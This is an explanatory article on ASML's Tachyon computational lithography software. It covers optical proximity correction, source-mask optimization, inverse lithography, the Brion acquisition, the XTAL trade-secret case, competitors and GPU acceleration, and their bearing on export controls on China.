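# ASML's Tachyon computational lithography software: what it does, who competes with it, and export controls on China

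## How software corrects chip patterns, and how ASML came to own Brion (2002–2007)

ASML's Tachyon is a family of computer programs for chip factories. ASML, a Dutch company, leads the world market in lithography scanners, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Starting from the circuit layer a designer wants, Tachyon calculates what pattern to put on the photomask, the plate whose image the scanner projects, and how to light the mask so that the right shapes appear on the wafer. Engineers call this work computational lithography. It uses computer models to predict, correct, optimize and verify what a lithography process will print.

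Because of export controls on China, people ask whether Tachyon is a chokepoint, meaning a product that advanced chipmaking needs and very few suppliers can provide. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so they print their finest patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. These patterns are close to the limits of the DUV optics, where an uncorrected mask gives a badly distorted image. Without correction software, the DUV scanners would be much less useful to Chinese factories.

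### Why the printed image differs from the mask

In a DUV scanner, laser light passes through a shaped opening, which sets the angles at which it strikes the mask. The mask is a glass or quartz plate with a thin metal film, and light gets through wherever the mask maker has etched the film away. Lenses then project an image of the mask, typically at a quarter of its size, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive layer called resist. Developing the resist leaves a relief copy of the image, which guides the later steps that build the circuit.

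The copy is imperfect because light diffracts, or spreads out, when it passes through small openings. The finer the detail on the mask, the wider the angle at which its light leaves. A lens collects light only up to a certain angle, so it loses the light that carries the finest detail. As a result, sharp corners print round. The ends of lines print short, an effect called line-end pullback. Light from neighbouring shapes also overlaps, so two lines that are equally wide on the mask can print at different widths if one stands alone and the other is in a dense group.

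A short formula gives the finest repeating pattern that a scanner can print:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular grating, or the width of one line when the lines and spaces are equally wide. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts. The lower the factor k1, the harder a process pushes its optics.

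The best DUV scanners use 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. At a k1 of 0.30, they print a half-pitch of 0.30 × 193 / 1.35, or about 43 nm. The optics prevent k1 from going below 0.25 in a single exposure, which limits the half-pitch to about 36 nm. *System and method for lithography simulation* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2006), a patent on Brion's first system, gives the highest spatial frequency in the light at the wafer as 2 × aperture / wavelength, regardless of the illumination or the corrections on the mask. One full cycle of line and space therefore cannot be shorter than wavelength / (2 × aperture), and half of that cycle is 0.25 × wavelength / aperture.

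EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With an aperture of 0.33, a k1 of 0.30 corresponds to a half-pitch of about 12 nm. An EUV scanner can print a 36 nm pattern, the limit for a single DUV exposure, at a comfortable k1 of about 0.87. Software cannot take a single DUV exposure below 36 nm, but it can make a process usable when k1 is near its lower limit. Finer DUV patterns require multipatterning, which splits one dense layer over several exposures or process steps.

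### Correcting the mask

The main remedy is optical proximity correction (OPC), which changes the shapes on a mask so that the printed shapes match the design. By 2005 this was already routine in China. *A methodology of integrated post tape-out flow* (2005), by Chi-Yuan Hung of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, described chips with features under half the wavelength of the light used to print them as almost impossible to make without OPC.

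Early OPC followed rules. Engineers printed test patterns, measured the errors and drew up a table of corrections that specified, for example, how many nanometres to extend a line end given the empty space in front of it. Such a table is quick to apply, but it works only when a few measurements describe a shape's surroundings well enough. As patterns got denser, there were too many different surroundings for engineers to tabulate. Model-based OPC replaces the table with a simulation of the actual layout.

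To correct the end of a straight line, the software first cuts the outline into short segments that it can move separately, one across the tip and several along each side. It then simulates how the line will print and measures the edge placement error at each segment, which is the distance between the printed edge and its position in the design. If the tip prints 20 nm short, the software pushes the tip segment outward and may widen the line just behind it, giving the mask shape a hammerhead look. A second simulation might show the tip 8 nm short and the sides bulging by 2 nm. The software then moves the tip out again, pulls the side segments in, and repeats the cycle until every error is within tolerance. A University of Massachusetts thesis, *GPU Based Lithography Simulation and OPC*, describes the same loop of changing the mask and simulating again.

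The loop takes several rounds because moving a mask edge seldom moves the printed edge by the same amount. Lithographers call the ratio between the two movements the mask error enhancement factor. Each move also changes the light that falls on neighbouring shapes, so their segments need adjusting again.

Each simulation has an optical part and a chemical part. A scanner lights the mask from many angles at once, which makes an exact calculation slow. The usual shortcut replaces the real optics with a list of simpler optical systems, ranked by importance, and adds up their images. Cong and Zou (2009), in *FPGA-Based Hardware Acceleration of Lithographic Aerial Image Simulation*, write it as:

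I(x, y) ≈ Σ wₖ · |(O ⊗ φₖ)(x, y)|², summed over k = 1 to K

Here I is the intensity of the light at a point on the wafer and O is the mask pattern. Each φₖ is a kernel, a small image of how one of the simpler systems blurs a point, and wₖ is that system's weight. The symbol ⊗ means applying the blur to the whole pattern. A larger K gives a more accurate image but takes longer to compute.

A resist model then uses the light intensity to predict where the edges of the printed pattern will fall. The simplest version places an edge wherever the intensity crosses a fixed threshold. Better versions also model the resist's chemistry, and engineers tune them against measurements of real wafers. Tuning a model for one process of the 45 nm generation took many thousands of electron-microscope measurements and weeks or months of work, according to *OPC model separability speeds computational lithography*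 (2008), an article by Brion and ASML engineers in Solid State Technology. A copy of the software is therefore of limited use without a model fitted to the factory that runs it.

### Why a full chip takes so much computing

The calculation for one line end is small, but a chip layer holds an enormous number of shapes, and by the early 2000s the data for a single layer could reach tens of gigabytes. The software cannot correct a repeated shape once and copy the answer everywhere, because the shapes around it differ from place to place. Every point on the wafer depends on everything within a few microns, and the software has to repeat the calculation for every kernel in every round of the loop.

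Chipmakers coped by accepting cruder models. *Review of computational lithography modeling* (Lai, 2012) divides the field into fast empirical models, used to correct and verify patterns, and rigorous physical models, which take too many resources to run on a full chip. Ye and colleagues estimated that the rigorous programs could handle a few square microns, while a chip of one square centimetre covers 100 million. In *Accuracy, speed, new physical phenomena* (2006), Chris Mack, a former vice-president at the inspection company KLA-Tencor, rated the full-chip models as 3 to 10 times less accurate than the physical ones, over a much narrower range of conditions.

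The process window is the range of focus and exposure dose within which a pattern still prints acceptably. It matters because no factory holds its scanners perfectly steady, and a mask corrected only for ideal focus and dose may fail when either drifts. In *Future challenges in computational lithography*, published in Solid State Technology, Jim Wiley, a technical director at Brion, estimated that correcting a state-of-the-art microprocessor for ideal conditions took about 10 CPU-years, and that treating focus and dose as variables would take about 100. On a cluster of 1,000 processors, the first would take about four days and the second more than a month. Brion sold a faster alternative, so the estimate is not neutral, but the tenfold increase follows from having to simulate many combinations of focus and dose instead of one.

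### Checking the mask before anyone makes it

OPC verification is a separate job from correction. After correction has rewritten the mask pattern, verification simulates how the finished pattern will print at many points in the process window, compares the result with the design, and lists the places where lines might break, merge or print too far from their intended positions. Engineers then repair those places.

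The main reason to do this early is to save money. Mack estimates that a fault found before the mask is made may take a few days and thousands of dollars to fix, while one found during wafer manufacture could easily cost 10 to 100 times as much, with a similar increase in lost time. Verification is also particularly well suited to a fast simulator, because it requires only one simulation of the layout for each combination of focus and dose, with no repeated adjustments. A factory can run it after whatever correction tool it already owns.

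Brion did not invent the idea, and it had serious competition in speed from the start. Sahouria, Granik and colleagues at Mentor Graphics, now part of Siemens, had already built a simulator fast enough to check whole chips (*Full-chip Process Simulation for Silicon DRC*). KLA-Tencor sold a verification system called DesignScan, which Cheng, Chou and colleagues (2006) presented with engineers from the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC in *Bridging the Gap Between Design and Mask*. Mack also reported that a system he and colleagues had described in 2005 used special supercomputing hardware to simulate a chip 8 mm square at 35 combinations of focus and dose in two hours.

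### Brion's machine

Brion Technologies started in 2002 in Santa Clara, California. VentureBeat reported that the company raised close to $30 million from a group led by U.S. Venture Partners that included Stanford University. Its first product, Tachyon, shipped in 2003 and combined software with racks of computers that had purpose-built accelerator boards.

The design depended on treating the mask as an image. Chip layouts come as polygons, and software that works on polygons has to handle many special cases. Ye and colleagues converted the polygons into a grey-level image, so that most of the work was the same arithmetic on every pixel. The pixels could be coarse because the optics cut off all detail above a known frequency. A pixel as wide as wavelength / (4 × aperture), or 74 nm for a 193 nm scanner with an aperture of 0.65, loses nothing from the image at the wafer.

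The hardware was divided the same way. In the version Ye and colleagues describe, two ordinary Intel Xeon processors handled the polygons, and four field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips with reconfigurable circuits, handled the pixels. They rated the accelerator, when fully busy, as equivalent to roughly 25 Xeons. According to Cong and Zou, *Optimized Hardware and Software for Fast Full-chip Simulation*, an early technical paper by Yu Cao and colleagues at Brion, reported that a unit of two processors and four FPGAs ran 20 times as fast as a single-processor node.

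Both figures come from Brion, and Cong and Zou give some reason to treat them with caution. The most computationally demanding step in Brion's method is the Fourier transform, a standard way to apply a blur to a whole image, and FPGAs typically sped it up only 2 to 8 times. Simplified fixed-point arithmetic, which Tachyon used, can increase the speedup with some loss of accuracy. Cong and Zou's own accelerator kept the shapes as polygons and ran 15 times as fast as software on one microprocessor, so Brion's approach was one of several that worked. Brion's pixel method had an advantage on dense layers because its running time depends only on the chip's area, while the polygon method slows down as shapes crowd together.

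Speed let Brion sell verification across the whole process window. *Predictive focus exposure modeling (FEM) for full-chip lithography* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2006) presented a single model covering the whole window and tested it against wafers from several customers. Correction came later, as Brion's work with the Crolles2 Alliance shows. The alliance was a joint development centre in France run by STMicroelectronics, Philips and Freescale. Brion began working with it in April 2005, and the centre had installed a Tachyon inspection product by September, according to *Brion Joins Crolles2 Alliance* (2005). In June 2006 the partners were using Tachyon verification in production for the 65 nm generation (Brion Technologies, *Brion's LMC Put in 65nm Volume Production by Crolles2 Alliance*, 2006). They then signed an agreement to develop correction with Tachyon for the upcoming 45 nm generation.

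Mask makers bought the system too. Japan's DNP installed one to check corrected patterns before production, Silicon Semiconductor reported. In *Brion Introduces Tachyon 2.0 Computational Lithography System* (2007), Brion Technologies said that by early 2007 more than 20 chipmakers verified designs with Tachyon and that it had built more than 50 racks. One rack of the new Tachyon 2.0 did the work of four old ones, and the system could use up to 256 kernels and take in surroundings up to 8 microns across. A correction or verification job for one square centimetre still typically took about 12 hours, a Brion vice-president told Vogler for *Brion powers up to meet DPT challenges at 32nm-22nm* (2008). The next version, Tachyon 2.5, cut that to four or five hours.

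### The sale to ASML

ASML agreed to buy Brion on 19 December 2006 for $270 million in cash, about nine times what investors had put in. ASML's announcement (2006) called Brion the leader in OPC verification and "rapidly expanding" in correction, which roughly matches the order in which the Crolles2 partners had adopted its products.

ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, expected the combination of simulation and scanners to give customers better images, higher yields and a faster route to market. As chipmakers pushed k1 down, a scanner's value to them depended increasingly on the quality of the mask corrections. Brion's chief executive, Eric Chen, expected the leading scanner maker's support to widen Brion's reach and speed its growth. When the purchase closed on 8 March 2007, ASML (2007) said it would also bring "key lithography know-how" to the software. A scanner maker knows details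 of its own lenses and light sources that an outside software company has to estimate or ask for.

Chen stayed on, and Brion became a wholly owned subsidiary that kept supporting its existing products. Its engineers remained in Santa Clara. *System and method for lithography simulation* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2011), a later patent from the same family, lists ASML Netherlands B.V. as the owner. Tachyon had a Dutch parent and Californian developers, so both American and Dutch export rules could later apply to it.

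## Tying the software to the scanner (2007–2019)

Because ASML made both the scanners and the software, it could use measurements of its scanners to make Tachyon's models more accurate, and use Tachyon's predictions to help choose settings for its customers' scanners.

### Choosing the light and the mask together

The shape of a scanner's light, which engineers call the source, affects which patterns print well. When light hits a fine grating of lines straight on, the diffracted beams that carry the pattern miss the lens. If the light comes in at a slant, one of those beams enters the lens along with the undeflected beam, and the two form an image of the lines. Vertical lines therefore need light from the left and right, and horizontal lines need it from above and below. A chip layer may have both, along with holes, corners and isolated shapes, so its source is a compromise. The best mask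 corrections also depend on the source.

Source-mask optimization (SMO) computes the source and the mask together. An older method alternated between them, choosing a source, adding assist features (mask shapes too small to print that help a nearby shape print well), correcting the mask, and then adjusting the source again. *An innovative Source-Mask co-Optimization (SMO) method for extending low k1 imaging* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2008) compared the two methods and found that SMO gave a significantly larger process window. Vogler reported that when ASML launched Tachyon SMO, the company claimed a gain of more than 40% over earlier iterative techniques.

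*Fast freeform source and mask co-optimization method* (Chen, Ye and Cao, 2013), an ASML patent, describes the calculation. The software represents the source and the mask each as a grid of pixels, whose values are the variables. Each source pixel holds the brightness of the light from one small range of angles, and each mask pixel can take any shade between clear and opaque.

The software also needs a cost, a single number for how badly a given source and mask perform. Engineers mark points along the edges of the design and choose several combinations of focus and dose that span the process window they want. The natural cost is the worst edge placement error at any point under any of these conditions. A maximum is awkward to optimize because it depends on only one point at a time, so Chen and colleagues replace it with a sum:

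F = Σ w(c, e) · |(I(c, e) − T) / S(c, e)|ᵖ, summed over every condition c and point e

Here I is the light intensity at the point, T is the threshold at which an edge prints, and S is how steeply the intensity changes there. The fraction estimates the edge placement error. If the intensity is 0.02 above the threshold and changes by 0.01 per nanometre, the edge is about 2 nm out of place. The weight w lets engineers prioritize places such as line ends. A large power p makes the worst errors dominate. A 4 nm error counts 4 times as much as a 2 nm error when p = 2, and 256 times as much when p = 8.

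Next, the software calculates the gradient, which is how much the cost function would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It adjusts all the pixels in the direction that lowers the cost function, and repeats this until no small change helps. Chen and colleagues derived formulas that give the whole gradient in roughly the time of one image simulation. They estimated that earlier methods would take weeks or months on a PC to optimize one small, moderately complex piece of layout, while a practical product had to finish within about a day.

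The result is an ideal source and a grey mask, neither of which anyone can manufacture. The software converts the source into one that the scanner can produce and restricts the mask to fixed shades. It also places small seeds for assist features where the grey mask suggests they would help. It then optimizes everything again within the limits of the scanner and the mask maker, letting the seeds grow, shrink or move. ASML's knowledge of its scanners helps here, as Tachyon SMO used parameters measured on them and had access to the company's database of scanner specifications.

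### From a few clips to a whole chip

SMO is too slow to run on a full chip, so engineers run it on a sample of patterns. The scanner uses the same source for everything on the mask, however, so the source also has to suit the patterns outside the sample. Another ASML patent, *Pattern selection for full-chip source and mask optimization* (Liu, 2013), describes how to choose a good sample.

Engineers start with about 50 to 1,000 clips, which are small pieces of layout that cover the chip's difficult patterns, and the software picks 15 to 50 of them. Liu compared several ways of choosing. One method calculates the directions in which each clip diffracts light, groups similar clips and takes one from each group. Clips that diffract light in similar ways need similar illumination, so one can represent the others. This method took the least time of those compared and came closest to the process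 window of a full optimization. It also needs no starting source and no model of the resist.

After optimizing the source for the sample, the software adds assist features and OPC to the full set of clips and simulates them across the process window. If the full set performs within 10% of the sample, the source is ready for the whole chip. Otherwise, the software adds the worst clips to the sample and starts again. In *Critical Pattern Selection Based on Diffraction Spectrum Analysis* (2020), Liao, Li and colleagues used Tachyon to test their own method of choosing clips and obtained a better process window than with ASML's method. Most of them worked at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

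### The programmable illuminator

Computed sources are useful only if a scanner can produce them. Scanners had shaped their light with diffractive optical elements, patterned plates that can produce even irregular, freeform sources, but each new shape requires a new plate. In January 2010, ASML first installed its FlexRay illuminator, which uses an array of small movable mirrors instead. Each mirror directs its share of the laser light to a chosen part of the source, so the scanner can form a new shape on demand without blocking any light.

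In July 2010 ASML and imec, a Belgian research centre, described a test of Tachyon SMO and FlexRay on a memory cell of the 22 nm generation (*Imec, ASML demonstrate potential of 193nm immersion lithography with freeform illumination* (2010)). The cell covered 0.078 square microns, and its contact and metal layers needed double patterning.

Even with Tachyon, DUV printing left much less room for error than EUV. In *22nm node imaging and beyond*, van Setten, Mouraille and colleagues (2010) printed the same cell design with a DUV scanner, using Tachyon SMO and FlexRay, and with an experimental EUV scanner that needed only simple corrections. The DUV process tolerated about 100 to 130 nm of focus drift and a 10 to 12% range of dose, compared with more than 300 nm and 32 to 47% for EUV. On the DUV contact layer, a 1 nm error in the size of a mask hole (measured at wafer scale) changed the printed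 hole by 4.4 to 6.4 nm, compared with about 1.5 nm in an EUV simulation. Chinese factories that print fine layers without EUV face similarly narrow margins, even with a well-chosen source.

EUV scanners later gained flexible illuminators too. Liddle, Zimmermann and colleagues (2017), from ASML and the optics company Zeiss, showed that such an illuminator could form an SMO source for a logic chip without losing light.

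### Assist features, EUV effects and selective correction

Freeform sources made assist features harder to place. Engineers had used rules to set the features' size and position, but the best position depends on the source, in a more complicated way when the source is irregular. ASML (2011) described "an explosion" in the number of rules, which took many rounds of test masks and wafers to develop.

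ASML's Tachyon MB-SRAF used a model to place assist features. One fast method maps where an assist feature would most improve the process window, then turns the most promising pixels into simple shapes that a mask maker can write. Earlier model-based methods were too slow for a full chip or produced intricate shapes that made masks very expensive. ASML said its version typically took about as long as OPC on the same layer, so using it roughly doubled the computing time. A researcher at the memory maker Hynix credited it with speeding up the company's development of advanced memory chips.

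EUV required changes to the model itself. Light hits the reflective EUV mask at 6° from the perpendicular, so the raised pattern on the mask casts a shadow. Van Setten and colleagues explain that this makes horizontal and vertical lines print at different widths, and that the difference varies across the exposed area. EUV optics also produce more stray light, called flare, than DUV optics. The effect of flare on a shape depends on how densely the surrounding mask is patterned.

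In September 2010, ASML launched Tachyon NXE, which added these effects using data from the NXE:3100, the company's pre-production EUV scanner (ASML, 2010). ASML reported that in tests on memory-chip patterns, one Tachyon system corrected a full EUV exposure field of about 8 square centimetres in under eight hours. The company planned to ship only six of these scanners before mid-2011, so most chipmakers had little chance to collect their own measurements.

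Flexible Mask Optimization (FMO), launched in 2012, reduced computation by applying the more computationally intensive methods only where they help most. *Full-chip source and mask optimization* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) describes using different OPC techniques on areas of a chip that differ in sensitivity to process variation. FMO also adjusts the shapes near the borders between these areas so that repairing one fault does not create another.

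ASML claimed that FMO could prepare the final mask data, a step called tape-out, in one-third of the time competing technologies needed, according to Solid State Technology's *ASML’s Brion combines OPC techniques for faster 2Xnm lithography mask tapeout* (2012). The reported 15–20% reduction in mask complexity is also the vendor's figure. STMicroelectronics tried using FMO to repair weak spots and found fewer defects on a contact layer and no new ones caused by the repairs.

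### Measuring wafers and resetting scanners

ASML sells scanners, computational lithography and wafer measurement as one linked system, which it calls holistic lithography. Tachyon corrects the mask and predicts which patterns have the smallest process windows. The factory prints wafers and measures those patterns, for example with ASML's YieldStar instruments. Engineers then compare the measurements with the predictions. If a scanner has drifted or differs from the one in the model, they can adjust its settings. If the model is wrong, they refit it before correcting the next mask.

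In December 2008, ASML (2008) announced LithoTuner, a product to compensate for differences between scanners. No two scanners have exactly the same lenses and sources, so the same mask prints slightly differently on each, and factories may restrict a chip to particular machines. The full-chip version of LithoTuner uses Tachyon's verification software to find the patterns that most need matching. It then finds adjustments to the aperture, dose and source that bring the scanners' prints closer together. ASML claimed that this improved matching by 30–70% over existing techniques.

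Shao, Oorschot and colleagues (2011), in *Improved fab CDU with FlexRay and LithoTuner*, used the two products to reduce optical proximity error, which is error in printed size that depends on the surrounding pattern. Simulation predicted a 39% reduction and the experiment gave 33%, so the model was fairly good at predicting what a change in the light would do on a real wafer.

### How much the scanner data is worth

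At the launch of LithoTuner, ASML's technology chief, Martin van den Brink, called ASML "the only company that can tie these capabilities together". If scanner data makes Tachyon more accurate than any rival can be, factories with ASML scanners have little choice of software.

Nikon's experience is evidence against this. The Japanese company also makes DUV scanners with freeform illuminators, but it works with outside software companies on SMO. In tests with the American software company Synopsys, Nikon's illuminator reproduced the computed sources almost perfectly and gave the process window the software had predicted, according to Nikon's *Enabling 193 nm Immersion Extension with Computational Lithography Solutions*. So a scanner maker can get the benefits of SMO by sharing data with a partner.

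Nikon also sells software that adjusts its scanners to print like other machines, including competitors'. In one example, it cut the matching error from about 1.5 nm to 0.75 nm. The software uses internal data from the Nikon scanner but needs only the measured sizes of printed features from the other machine. These results also come from a vendor, but they suggest that wafer measurements can replace some of a competitor's confidential data.

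When ASML launched Tachyon NXE, it promised a second product that would let customers include the effects of its EUV scanners in a broad range of simulation tools. It probably did this because chipmakers would have been slower to adopt EUV if they had to replace their existing software.

Tachyon's advantage is therefore mainly time and convenience. Its developers get data on a new ASML scanner first, before customers have printed enough wafers to fit their own models. Competitors depend on ASML's cooperation, especially in EUV, where no other company makes scanners. The advantage is probably smallest for DUV scanners that a factory has run for years, because the factory's own measurements can make up for much of the data competitors lack.

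### The XTAL case

Samsung, a major user of ASML scanners, was willing to buy OPC software from a newcomer, XTAL. Zongchang Yu, a former ASML engineer, founded XTAL in Silicon Valley in January 2014 and a sister company, Dongfang Jingyuan Electron, in Beijing a month later. XTAL recruited engineers from Brion, and in January 2016 it won a $27 million contract to supply the software to Samsung. These details come from trial testimony that Bloomberg described in a 2022 story, republished by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ASML said it had spent ten years and $100 million developing the technology that XTAL reproduced in two years.

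ASML sued XTAL in 2016 for stealing trade secrets. Accounts of what XTAL's staff took differ in detail. In a statement of 17 April 2019, ASML (2019) described it as source code and intellectual property for "Process Window Enhancement", a Brion business that brought in less than 1% of ASML's revenue. The Register's *Dutch chip-making specialist ASML rifles through pockets of rival XTAL* (2019) identified the product as Tachyon SMO. ASML's forensic experts testified that an engineer who became XTAL's IT director had copied all 2 million lines of the source code for ASML's OPC software. The engineer then put part of it on a server that about 30 people at XTAL and Dongfang could use. XTAL's lawyer admitted that the engineer had stolen the code, but said that nobody else at XTAL knew and that the company never used it.

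On 28 November 2018 a California jury awarded ASML $223 million, plus $1.2 million for the cost of its investigation (Grimes, 2018). XTAL filed for bankruptcy the following month. On 3 May 2019 the court entered a final judgment of $845 million and barred XTAL from Brion's line of business for a time. ASML (2019) said it could not collect the money but would receive most or all of XTAL's intellectual property. The damages mainly reflected the development costs that XTAL had avoided, rather than lost sales. ASML said it had lost no business, because the deal with its South Korean customer, which had also invested in XTAL, fell through. It rejected suggestions that Samsung had acted maliciously (ASML).

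In April 2019 the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported that Chinese spies had stolen ASML's secrets. It described the thieves as senior research staff with indirect ties to China's science ministry, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chinese spies steal secrets from Dutch chip maker ASML* (2019). ASML (2019) rejected this the same day. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, blamed "a handful of our own employees" who had broken the law to enrich themselves. In its 17 April statement, the company said that XTAL had South Korean and Chinese funding, but that ASML had found no evidence of direct Chinese government involvement.

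ASML had taken a different position at the trial, where its lead attorney called the theft "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government", according to the Bloomberg story. The judge told ASML to limit its allegations to XTAL, so the verdict did not settle whether the Chinese state was involved. ASML had reasons to emphasise China in court, and to play it down in public because China was one of its largest markets.

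Two former employees later pleaded guilty to criminal charges of taking computer data. Prosecutors also charged Yu, who had left for China before the authorities tried to make an arrest in May 2019. By 2022 Yu was running Dongfang, and one of its engineers had co-written the clip-selection paper by Liao and colleagues. ASML's annual report for 2021 warned that Dongfang was marketing products in China that might infringe ASML's rights, according to DatacenterDynamics' *ASML engineer who fled charges of stealing chip tech is living comfortably*.

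## Inverse lithography, GPUs and competition from Siemens and Synopsys (to 2026)

Chipmakers can buy alternatives to Tachyon from companies more established than XTAL. Synopsys, a Californian supplier of chip-design software, sells Proteus. The German company Siemens sells Calibre, which it gained when it bought Mentor Graphics in 2017. ASML and both of these rivals have worked on inverse lithography (ILT), which computes the mask from the desired wafer image as a mathematical optimization problem. ILT can give better masks than OPC, but it takes far more computing.

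### How inverse lithography works

While OPC moves the edges of the designer's shapes, ILT starts from the image needed on the wafer and searches for a mask that produces it. The software starts with a trial mask, simulates the print, adjusts the mask and repeats. It cannot calculate the mask directly from the image, because the lens loses the finest detail of the mask and many different masks give almost the same image.

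Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*, set out the calculation. The mask M is a grid of pixels. The light intensity I at each point on the wafer comes from the same weighted sum of blurred images that OPC uses. A smooth step then represents the resist:

Z = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(I − t)))

Z is close to 1 where the light is strong enough to expose the resist and close to 0 elsewhere. The parameter t is the resist's threshold, and a sets how sharply Z rises from 0 to 1. With a = 50, an intensity 0.05 above the threshold gives a Z of about 0.92, and 0.05 below gives about 0.08. If Z jumped abruptly from 0 to 1, most small changes to the mask would not affect it, so the software could not calculate which ones help.

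The cost measures how far the print is from the target pattern T:

F = Σ (Z − T)², summed over all points

*Inverse Lithography Technology (ILT) Under Chip Manufacture Context* (Meng, Chen and Ni, 2026) describes two common additions, both also used in source-mask optimization. Engineers can give critical features more weight and sum the objective function over several combinations of focus and dose.

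The software then calculates the gradient G and changes all the pixels at once:

new M = old M − δ · G

The factor δ keeps the steps small enough for the calculation to converge. If G is 20 at one pixel and δ is 0.01, the software darkens that pixel by 0.2.

This calculation doesn't favour straight edges or right angles. Because the optics smooth out fine detail, the gradient changes gradually from one pixel to the next, and the borders between clear and opaque areas become curved. New shapes can also appear in empty parts of the mask if their light would help. In one version, the level-set method, the software represents the mask as a surface and places a shape wherever the surface rises above a fixed height. Meng and colleagues give the example of a contact hole that gains two assist features as the surface around it rises. OPC adds assist features in a separate step.

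### Masks that a factory can make

Without further limits, inverse lithography produces masks that nobody can manufacture. *A Morphological Approach to Inverse Lithography* (Bellaard, Smets and colleagues, 2026), from ASML and Eindhoven University of Technology, lists three requirements. Every part of the mask must be fully clear or fully opaque, apart from edges one pixel wide. Its shapes must be at least as wide as the beam that draws them. The gaps between shapes also need a minimum width, because a slightly misplaced beam would close a thin gap.

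Their test for width is whether discs of a chosen size can fill a shape completely. No disc reaches into the tip of a sharp corner, so the same test limits how tightly an edge can curve. The software measures the areas that the discs cannot reach and adds them to the cost as penalties:

cost = (print error)² + (difference between prints at extreme settings)² + λ₁ · (grey pixels)² + λ₂ · (thin gaps)² + λ₃ · (thin shapes)²

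Bellaard and colleagues use penalties instead of strict rules because a mask with three shapes cannot change gradually into one with four without breaking the rules. The penalty weights λ increase during the run, so the mask can break the rules more at the start.

On 500 test patterns, the penalties cut the score for rule violations by 98%, while the average print error rose only from 18.5 to 20.9. An earlier method, CurvyILT, had an error of 30.7 and more than twice the violations, although its prints varied less with focus and dose. The penalties also raised computing time for each small pattern from about 2.1 to 3.7 seconds. These results may not hold for advanced chips, because the patterns come from a 2013 contest dataset that Meng and colleagues consider outdated.

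### From trouble spots to whole chips

Inverse lithography is older than Brion. Yang and colleagues trace it to 1981, when researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison flipped mask pixels at random and kept the changes that improved the image. Luminescent Technologies, a California company, announced the first commercial product in 2005. Soon afterwards, SMIC used inverse lithography on its first 65 nm chip design and obtained a larger process window. Meng and colleagues report that Intel developed its own version and made an experimental mask for a 65 nm microprocessor, with yields comparable to its normal production.

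For years, however, most chipmakers used ILT only on hot spots, the small areas of a chip that are hardest to print. ILT took about ten times as long as OPC, which made it impractical for a full chip. Curved masks were also slow to make, because the usual mask writers drew with rectangular shots of an electron beam and needed many tiny rectangles to approximate a curve. Interest fell further around 2010 because many engineers expected EUV to make such elaborate corrections less important.

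Multi-beam mask writers removed much of the manufacturing problem. In 2016, IMS Nanofabrication introduced a machine that writes with 262,000 electron beams at once. It sets the dose at each pixel separately, so a curved pattern takes hardly any longer to write than a rectangular one. The Japanese company NuFlare introduced a similar machine in 2022.

Computing improved over the same period. In 2019, the American company D2S calculated a full-chip ILT mask in about 48 hours on a purpose-built cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs). Writing the mask took about 12 hours. A 2020 technique extended full-chip ILT to the older mask writers.

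Meng and colleagues report that Samsung and SK Hynix now use full-chip ILT widely for memory chips, whose repeated patterns reduce the work. Among logic chipmakers, only Intel and TSMC have applied it to whole chips, and not yet on a large scale. A full-chip run often takes more than 100 hours, so many factories use ILT for critical areas and OPC for the rest. Factories in mainland China make limited use of ILT, partly because they lack multi-beam writers, but the lack of EUV scanners has encouraged Chinese research on ILT for DUV.

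### Neural networks in Tachyon

ASML found a way to get some of the benefit of ILT without running it on the whole chip. In *Efficient full-chip SRAF placement using machine learning for best accuracy*, Wang, Baron and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to place assist features. Each training example paired a target layout with the grey mask that Tachyon's inverse engine had calculated for it. For a new layout, the network predicts a map of where assist features would help, and Tachyon places them accordingly, without running the slow inverse calculation.

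Wang and colleagues reported a larger process window with the network than with Tachyon's earlier model-based placement. They also wanted more consistent results, because the earlier method could place assist features differently around identical patterns, depending on how each pattern lined up with the simulation grid. In ASML's 2017 tests, the network cut the time for placing assist features in a normal OPC job to one-seventh. It shortened ILT runs by only 34%, probably because the optimizer still had to refine the network's output.

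ASML called the product Newron SRAF. *Full-chip application of machine learning SRAFs on DRAM case* (2019) describes choosing training patterns as one of the biggest challenges, and ASML evaluated a second deep-learning tool to choose them. Chipmakers are also reluctant to share layouts, which contain their customers' secrets, so a supplier cannot easily train one network on examples from many of them.

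### Moving the work to GPUs

Brion had built Tachyon around FPGAs, but GPUs later proved faster and easier to program for this work. In 2023, NVIDIA launched cuLitho, a library of GPU routines that other companies can build into their lithography software. Van Gerven's *ASML teams up with Nvidia for computational litho* reports NVIDIA's claim that cuLitho made the work up to 40 times faster and let factories produce three to five times as many masks a day. ASML was working with NVIDIA and planned to add GPU support to all its computational lithography products. In 2024, NVIDIA announced that Synopsys and TSMC had integrated cuLitho with their software.

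*Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA and imec, reports that optical simulation often accounts for half of an OPC run. In such cases, even an instant simulation would only halve the run time. Most of the remaining time goes to geometry, such as merging polygons, finding neighbouring edges and checking that the mask is manufacturable. GPUs are poorly suited to this work because the data for each step are scattered around the memory. NVIDIA rewrote these routines and reported that polygon operations ran 34 times as fast as on ordinary processors (CPUs), and searches for neighbouring edges 165 times as fast.

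Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested a version of Proteus with cuLitho on 25 EUV layouts for imec's 3 nm process, containing 1.6 billion polygons in total. On average, it ran 34 times as fast as the CPU version. A neural network that supplied a better starting mask halved the number of correction rounds and raised the speedup to 57-fold.

They then used some of the saved time to correct the mask for three focus settings, while the CPU version corrected it only for ideal focus. The GPU version was still 14 times as fast, or 24 times with the neural network. On real wafers, the tolerance for focus drift grew from 59 to 80 nm, and the average error in printed size fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nm. The extra focus settings produced these improvements, so a CPU cluster could match them, but much more slowly.

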